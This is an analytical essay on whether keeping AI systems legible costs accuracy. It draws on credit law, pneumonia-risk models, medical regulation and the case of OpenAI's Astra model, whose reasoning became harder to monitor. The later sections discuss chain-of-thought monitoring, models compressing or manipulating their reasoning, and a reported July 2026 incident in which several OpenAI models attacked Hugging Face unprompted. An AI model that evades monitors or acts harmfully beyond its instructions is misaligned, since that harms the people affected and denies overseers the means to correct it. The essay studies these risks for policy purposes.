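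Credit law's expectations about a model's inputs are the closest it comes to requiring human concepts. Unceta notes that an explanation can describe a model's behaviour correctly and still fail to meet regulatory requirements, because the factors it refers to mean nothing to a person. This has rarely mattered, since most credit data come in columns people understand, such as income and late payments. It would matter much more if lenders wanted a neural network to learn its own concepts from years of bank transactions. A lender would then have to translate those concepts into reasons an applicant could understand, or do without them. If the network were much more accurate than a scorecard, obeying the law could mean giving up far more accuracy than it has so far.

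## Has medicine given up accuracy for explanations?

Credit law requires lenders to give true reasons but lets them choose the model. Medical regulators have mostly asked for evidence that a device works, rather than for models that people can read. The case for requiring readable models might seem stronger in medicine, where a wrong prediction can kill someone. One research project in the 1990s did insist on them and gave up a lot of accuracy as a result.

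### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset their AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 86%, against 77% for logistic regression. On a second dataset they led by about 2 points. The researchers nevertheless judged neural networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

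The warning came from a less accurate method that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% matches the records, but a hospital that relied on it to send these patients home would quadruple their risk.

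The researchers knew how to correct what the neural network had learned about asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might have counted pregnancy as protective too, if pregnant women had also received more intensive care. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

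### Reading the model twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features such as age, temperature and blood tests. Their main model draws a curve for each feature and adds a small heat map for each of ten pairs of features. A patient gets points from every curve and map, and the total s gives the risk of death:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

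A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, close to the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to about 23% or more.

The table gives each method's AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths and, in a much larger task, for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.32% | 75.23% |
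| Curves only | 85.42% | 77.95% |
| Curves and pairs | 85.76% | 78.33% |
| Random forest | 84.60% | 76.71% |
| LogitBoost | 84.93% | 78.35% |

The readable model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly as accurate as the best model on readmission. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but the 1990s networks scored about 2 points higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia data. The readable model therefore probably scored about half a point lower than those networks.

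The study also includes a small test of how much accuracy is lost by using human categories. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ages 40 to 54 and 55 to 63. When Caruana and colleagues gave their own model those ranges instead of the exact numbers, its AUC fell by about 1 point. Most of its 1.4-point lead over logistic regression may therefore have come from fitting its own curves to the exact numbers.

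The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time the researchers could see others that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, so the decision to reject it looks sensible in hindsight.

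A doctor can repair the readable model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. But this would probably lower the model's AUC on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records died less often. The safer model can therefore score lower on accuracy when tested on such data.

Models also get harder to read as they grow. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a doctor could look through all of them. The readmission model had more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the largest contributions for individual patients. Another error like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among the terms they didn't examine.

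### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but some software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this. The software must (1) not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces, (2) work with ordinary medical information, (3) support a professional's decision, and (4) let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

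The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by identifying the inputs, describing the method and its data in plain language, and reporting how well the method performed in validation. The method can be machine learning, and people don't have to be able to read the model from start to finish, but a good test result isn't enough. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or show which variables influenced its suggestions, and it gives the clinician too little detail about the data to know whether the results apply to other patients. The FDA would treat this software as a device.

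Opaque software is still allowed, but it faces more regulation because its developer has to meet the requirements for medical devices. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns developers that the more of a "black box" their software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will classify it as a device.

Software that analyses medical images is always a device, so even a perfect explanation wouldn't qualify it for the exemption. A sepsis alarm doesn't qualify either, because a clinician has too little time to review the reasons for it. The exemption therefore rewards readable software mainly where patient records already consist of named quantities. It gives developers no reason to use human concepts for images, where those concepts are more likely to reduce accuracy.

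The European Union has separate rules for medical devices and for AI, and both will apply to most medical AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing says most AI devices need an independent assessment under the device rules, which makes them high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's duties for these devices start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

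In the European Commission's copy of the current AI Act, *Article 13* requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, but they must describe its ability to explain an output only "where applicable", which allows for systems that have no such ability. *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but the right covers only systems listed in one annex, and most medical devices are classed as high-risk under another.

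*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the European Commission limit these duties where product laws, including the device rules, already give equivalent protection. A Commission proposal to revise the device rules would remove medical devices from the high-risk duties by default, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

Official EU guidance sounds more demanding. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, the device rules and the AI Act together ensure that manufacturers design medical AI to be transparent and explainable. But neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act's transparency article forbids an opaque model that has been properly validated.

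Nobody seems to have counted how many authorised devices are opaque. Any count would depend on how "opaque" is defined, since a device might highlight part of a scan without showing how it reached its answer. The number is probably large, because complex neural networks dominate image analysis.

### Do explanations help clinicians?

Explanations could justify some loss of accuracy if they helped doctors catch a model's mistakes. The evidence that they do is mixed and mostly weak. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

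In one of the eight studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a map of the pixels that most affected it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, the map added about seven correct readings out of 875. Practice might explain those seven, because the surgeons used the map last.

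Another of the eight studies randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, produced the best understanding and the most trust. But the participants weren't experts, and more trust helps a patient only when the AI is right.

A better test is to include wrong advice and see whether people reject it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a study that did this with clinicians and found that explanations made them better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review also found signs of undue trust in 3 of the 11 studies it grouped under well-calibrated trust, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

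Encouraging doctors to think about their trust may not be enough either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a quasi-experiment in which physicians read patients' histories alongside possible diagnoses from an AI system. Prompting some of them to calibrate their trust didn't improve their diagnoses, and they still overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%.

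An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues may explain why the results vary. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* reports that explanations in the experiment reduced undue reliance on AI when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were equally complex. Prover–verifier training also relies on explanations being simpler than the task. A map of important pixels shows a surgeon where to look, but the surgeon still has to interpret the tissue there.

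Named concepts might be easier to check, since a dermatologist can see whether a mole has an irregular border. But a model that uses them may make more mistakes. On skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues' concept bottleneck model trailed the unconstrained network by 6.6 points, or 66 extra mistakes per 1,000 lesions. It would be the better assistant only if its concepts helped doctors correct at least 66 more mistakes per 1,000 lesions than they would with the unconstrained network. None of the clinician studies above tested this. The gap also varies by task, since Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray model lost no accuracy.

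### Can validation replace explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that insisting on explanations from AI systems could deprive patients of the most accurate diagnosis available. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They use both because experience and trials show that the drugs work. Medicine's understanding of causes is often incomplete, and plausible theories have sometimes supported treatments that did harm. London therefore thinks regulators should demand proof that a system is accurate for a defined use.

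Poor explanations strengthen his case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, warns that many methods make a system look more interpretable than it is. It recommends telling clinicians about a system's intended use, limits, uncertainty and supporting evidence, so they can decide when to trust it. A developer could supply all of this information for an opaque model.

The pneumonia study is the most serious difficulty for London's argument, because ordinary validation wouldn't have caught the asthma error. The researchers tested their models on patients held out of training, but those patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so predicting a low risk for asthmatic patients made a model more accurate on the test. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, whereas an AUC measures how well a model predicts what happened under the old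 treatment decisions.

London's comparison with drugs is stronger if validation means a trial in which the model's advice affects which patients are sent home. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma error, but only by endangering patients, whereas the researchers found it by reading a rule. Caruana and colleagues add that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

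Developers could use a readable model only to find errors in the data, fix them, and then deploy a more accurate neural network. This would have worked for asthma, but the rule learner that revealed the asthma problem missed the one with chest pain. Developers would therefore need a readable model good enough to find the same patterns as the network. If they had one, the network might add little accuracy, as on the pneumonia data.

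How much explanation to require may also depend on what the model is for. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review in which an accurate but opaque model is acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions require a full justification. It also proposes holding AI to the standard of explanation that people expect of human reasoning. Meeting that standard is much easier than giving a complete account of the computation, but a persuasive rationale could meet it without being faithful to the computation.

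### What medicine accepts instead

The researchers in the 1990s project gave up 9 AUC points on one of their datasets to have a model they could read. But they chose this themselves, for a planned clinical trial, and more accurate readable methods later removed most of the loss on the other dataset. Neither the American nor the European rules have made medicine as a whole accept a loss of that size. Medicine is therefore a weak precedent for a lasting loss of accuracy in exchange for legibility, though it does show that experts may accept one when they have seen a specific danger that accuracy figures don't reveal.

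Medicine mostly relies on outside assessment, evidence of performance for a stated use, and a clinician who can overrule the software, rather than on legible reasoning. The most useful evidence comes from testing the clinician and the software together. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, found that physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI assistance and 65% without it. The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The study measured this benefit without establishing how the AI reached its suggestions, but simulated consultations can't show whether real patients would do better.

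This kind of evidence is easiest to collect for a device with a narrow purpose and an outcome that researchers can check later. For example, they can compare a skin-lesion model's answers with biopsy results. A general-purpose AI system has no single intended use to validate, and on problems that people can't solve, researchers may have no independent result to compare its answers with.

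## Will competition favour AI systems whose concepts people cannot read?

A company that gives up capability to keep its general-purpose AI systems readable may be the only one to do so. It has no assurance that its competitors will do the same, whereas a lender that has to explain its refusals knows that its competitors do too. Some researchers expect companies that make this sacrifice to lose ground until most AI systems in use are unreadable. Whether that happens depends largely on how much capability is lost by keeping systems readable and how many developers have to accept that loss.

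### The selection argument

The argument rests on four premises. First, making a system legible makes it less capable or more expensive. Second, buyers choose mostly on capability and price. Third, a company that sells less can spend less on its next model, so an early disadvantage grows. Fourth, nothing forces its competitors to make their systems legible too. If all four hold, legible systems lose market share even if every developer would prefer to build them.

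Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the process in evolutionary terms. Companies copy designs that succeed, so those designs spread whether or not they are good for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies this to legibility. It counts an AI system as "selfish" if the system helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, because this reduces human control, whether or not the system intends it. The analogy with evolution is imperfect because companies can foresee the process and agree to change it. Hendrycks proposes several steps to counter it.

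The strength of the pressure depends on whether using human concepts lowers a system's performance, makes it more expensive to develop or delays its release. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) treats these as separate taxes. The 20 points of accuracy lost in the prover–verifier game are a performance tax. Labelling millions of bird attributes is a development tax, which a company pays once however many customers it has. Leike adds that most development costs don't rise with the size of the model.

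A performance tax affects every answer, and customers notice it. Leike suggests measuring it as the extra computing power needed to recover the lost performance. If a model has to attempt every task twice to match its competitor, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be prohibitive, because customers who pay to use a model over the internet can easily switch to another. By that standard, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, couldn't compete as general-purpose models. Adding labelled concepts to a language model, as Guide Labs did, might impose a small enough tax.

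Leike's own examples are mixed. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. But people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions over the original, which had 175 billion parameters. That training made the product more useful, so its tax was negative.

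Legibility could pay for itself in the same way only if buyers could see it, and often they can't. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to train on it. Customers may get a summary instead, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI found up to 80% of the summaries missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Customers can therefore compare two models' prices and accuracy but not how much their reasoning would reveal to a monitor. Although hiding the reasoning helps to keep it faithful, it also removes a commercial reason to make it readable.

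### A market with two groups of companies

Suppose two groups of companies start with equal sales, and one sells legible systems while the other sells unconstrained ones. If the unconstrained group's sales grow r times as fast each quarter, the legible group's share after n quarters is

1 / (1 + rⁿ).

With r = 1.02, the legible group has 40% of the market after 20 quarters, or five years. With r = 1.2, it has 2.5%. Its share would fall to 10% after about 28 years in the first case and three years in the second.

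The legible group's sales can grow even as its market share shrinks. If the unconstrained group grows by 20% a quarter and r is 1.02, the legible group still grows by 17.6% a quarter and ends up 26 times its original size. If r is 1.2 instead, the legible group doesn't grow.

The table shows how the legible share after five years changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | r = 1.02 at the start | r = 1.2 at the start |
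|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40% | 2.5% |
| The growth disadvantage halves every year | 46% | 19% |
| A quarter of all spending goes only to legible systems | 44% | 26% |
| Liability cuts the unconstrained group's sales by an extra 3% each quarter | 55% | 5% |
| A rule makes companies with 90% of the market legible | 86% | 19% |

Legible systems keep a large share of the market in every case if their disadvantage is small. If it is large, liability of this size hardly helps them, and a rule that exempts companies with a tenth of the market leaves those companies with about four fifths of it five years later, assuming buyers are free to use them. A rule that bound every seller would keep r at 1 and the shares equal.

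The weak point of the model is r, which nobody has measured. A 20% loss of accuracy doesn't imply 20% slower growth, because some buyers won't notice the difference and others will leave at once. The disadvantage could also shrink. For example, Bakker and Anwar's training for informative reasoning adds a stage of development, but customers lose nothing if it doesn't make the answers worse.

### How OpenAI used recurrent depth

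The first public test of the argument came on 1 September 2026, when the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, which repeats some of a model's layers before it writes each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains that the design appealed commercially because business customers were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models, and recurrent depth lets a developer get more out of a model of a given size.

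Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If that held for the largest models, a developer that refused to use looping would need two to ten times as much computing power as competitors that used it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built looped models that reduced memory use far more than computation, which suggests a much smaller reduction in computing power.

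According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited their use of the technique so that the reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is some evidence against the selection argument, since a leading developer apparently gave up some efficiency for legibility, though how much is unknown.

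Even doubling a model's layers, from 32 to 64, would cut the minimum number of written results in a 100-step calculation from three to one. Real reasoning is less orderly, but the example shows why critics cared where the limit would be set next time.

### Monitorability fell anyway

In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and often left out what a monitor needed. Sometimes Astra wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although part of that improvement came from flaws in the tests.

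AISI also measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems each model could solve without written reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on competition problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol did so on problems that take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI could generally still follow Astra's written reasoning, though the style was compressed and more phrases were unclear.

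Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline, none of which is recurrent depth. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this is the whole explanation. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), he estimates from Astra's general ability that it should have managed problems of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, so he thinks something else must account for the rest. He suspects recurrent depth, a change in training or accidental pressure on the reasoning text. His estimate extends a rough trend, and contamination could explain some of the excess. But the decline does seem to have surprised OpenAI, which in March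 had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol.

If Pachocki is right, the selection argument needs revising and becomes harder to answer. On his account, OpenAI improved pretraining, as every developer wants to do, and legibility declined as a side effect, without anyone having to choose an unreadable system over a readable one. A ban on recurrent depth wouldn't prevent that. To keep its models as dependent on written steps as before, a developer would have to forgo some of the improvement or run a smaller model for longer, and either choice would hurt performance. Mowshowitz therefore hopes that OpenAI is wrong about the cause, because a company can reverse a bad training decision more easily than it can give up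 intelligence.

### Would other developers follow?

Many of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and extending it until models reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

OpenAI's staff had a related worry that competitors would abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had. Pachocki responded to the report within hours, according to Mowshowitz, and said he wanted to prevent a race started by "confused reporting". Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, made the same point.

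Reassurance of this kind works only if developers would rather keep their models' reasoning readable when competitors do the same. Suppose readable reasoning is worth 5 units a year to a developer because it exposes faults. Abandoning it is worth 3 units if competitors keep theirs and 7 if they abandon it, because the developer would otherwise lose customers to cheaper models. The developer will then keep its reasoning readable unless it believes competitors have abandoned theirs, so a false rumour can start a race and accurate information can prevent one. If abandoning it is worth 7 units whatever competitors do, the developer will abandon it even with accurate information, and only a binding agreement would prevent that. Mowshowitz expects something closer to the second case, arguing that if greater depth works better, developers are unlikely to stay at a low depth for long.

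Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, including Pachocki, had already agreed in principle when they co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that called readable reasoning fragile. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the paper had asked developers to report this kind of change. OpenAI published detailed monitorability results with Astra, but not details of the architecture, which Pachocki promised for later.

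The commitments that followed were weak. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. He objects that the company didn't name the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell if OpenAI had crossed it. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher at the time, wanted leading developers to commit to never training a large model whose reasoning people can't monitor, but no such joint commitment existed in September.

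Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but thought a gradual slide towards many more repetitions would be very bad. Mowshowitz also cites a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained on a model's reasoning. A company can therefore make reasoning less readable by accident, even when it means to keep it readable.

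Chinese developers seem to have made no public statement about the Astra dispute or about keeping reasoning readable. Their record on readability is mixed. The Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were among those whose reasoning helped weaker models most in the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues. But researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance contributed to Zhu and colleagues' work on looped models, just as researchers at Meta worked on replacing written steps with latent ones. These research projects don't show what either company will sell.

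Competition with Chinese companies may also give American developers a reason to make reasoning less accessible. Kahn reports that the US government and American companies have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, including its reasoning. Latent reasoning is harder to copy, but a developer can get most of the same protection by having the model reason in words and keeping that reasoning private, as OpenAI does.

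Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't think readable reasoning was worth an agreement. He argued that it was always too fragile to be the basis of long-term safety, and that developers shouldn't make it a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a method early just because it will eventually fail, especially when they have no replacement. Shavit's reply is persuasive as long as developers keep working on replacements. Achiam's objection is stronger against a permanent rule, which could commit the whole industry to a kind of evidence that is already becoming less useful.

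### What legibility is worth to a developer

Legibility is also useful to developers, which the selection argument leaves out. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, said latent reasoning would have greatly undermined that investigation. If a developer can't find out why its model attacked another company, it will struggle to fix the model or reassure its customers.

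OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it makes that a system is safe enough to use. Pachocki expects progress in AI to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, developers who save money by making a system's reasoning unreadable may have to wait longer before they can use it responsibly. Developers who don't take the risk seriously would not be held back, at least until their systems failed badly enough to drive customers away.

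OpenAI also monitors all the work Astra does with software tools for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It doesn't give a figure, and the monitors read actions as well as reasoning, so this expense doesn't measure the legibility tax. But it shows that a company under intense competition will sometimes pay to monitor its own model.

Legible systems can also be viable outside the main market. Leike considers AI systems that do safety research inside a company, where they don't have to win customers. If that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to only 11%. A developer could use slow, readable models to check fast, unreadable ones, provided the slow models were capable enough to follow the fast ones' work.

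Regulated buyers create less demand for legible AI systems than they seem to. As credit and medicine show, they mostly need accurate reasons for particular decisions or evidence that a product works, and an unconstrained model can often provide both. They would support a separate market for legible systems only if regulators asked for more.

Early choices may be hard to undo. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Alex Mallen warns that groups of AI agents might start communicating in internal numbers because it is more efficient, and that returning to language would then be very expensive. In the market model, the disadvantage of legible systems would then grow each year.

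### Sharing the cost

Leike concluded in 2022 that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain large alignment taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them. By September 2026, several people in the industry were asking for something similar, but only some of their proposals would protect legibility.

Kokotajlo's proposal for an industry-wide standard on monitorability would require every developer to keep its models' reasoning informative enough for a monitor, so none could gain by giving up monitorability. A limit on how much a model can compute between written words is easier to define, and an auditor could check it by inspecting the model's design. But it wouldn't require the written text to be informative, and it wouldn't stop better pretraining from reducing how much a model needs to write.

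Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. A developer could meet these standards with any convincing evidence, including behavioural tests or readings of a model's internal activity. Developers could also use any such evidence in the audits proposed by the policy specialist Dean Ball, who compares the Astra dispute to arguing on social media about a company's accounts without audited figures. Auditors who inspect a model's architecture could end false rumours about it even if no rule required its reasoning to be readable.

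Liability also lets developers choose how to prevent harm, but it could reward legibility indirectly. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability. If courts treated missing or uninformative reasoning as a reason to presume that a developer was at fault, readable reasoning would help protect developers from liability.

Slower development would give companies time to work on legibility without losing ground, though they might not use it for that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both already reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, after the incidents of 2026. She warns, however, that it is premature to talk of auditors verifying such commitments, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would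 try to escape human control. Until there are, a standard that formally requires only testing may still depend on readable reasoning, which is some of the best evidence auditors have.

A legibility standard would have its own measurement problems. Astra's reasoning is much more informative when it is long, so a developer could pass a test at high reasoning effort and then sell the model mostly at low effort, where it writes little. The standard would have to cover the settings customers use, and the developer would then have to pay for longer reasoning in every answer that needed it.
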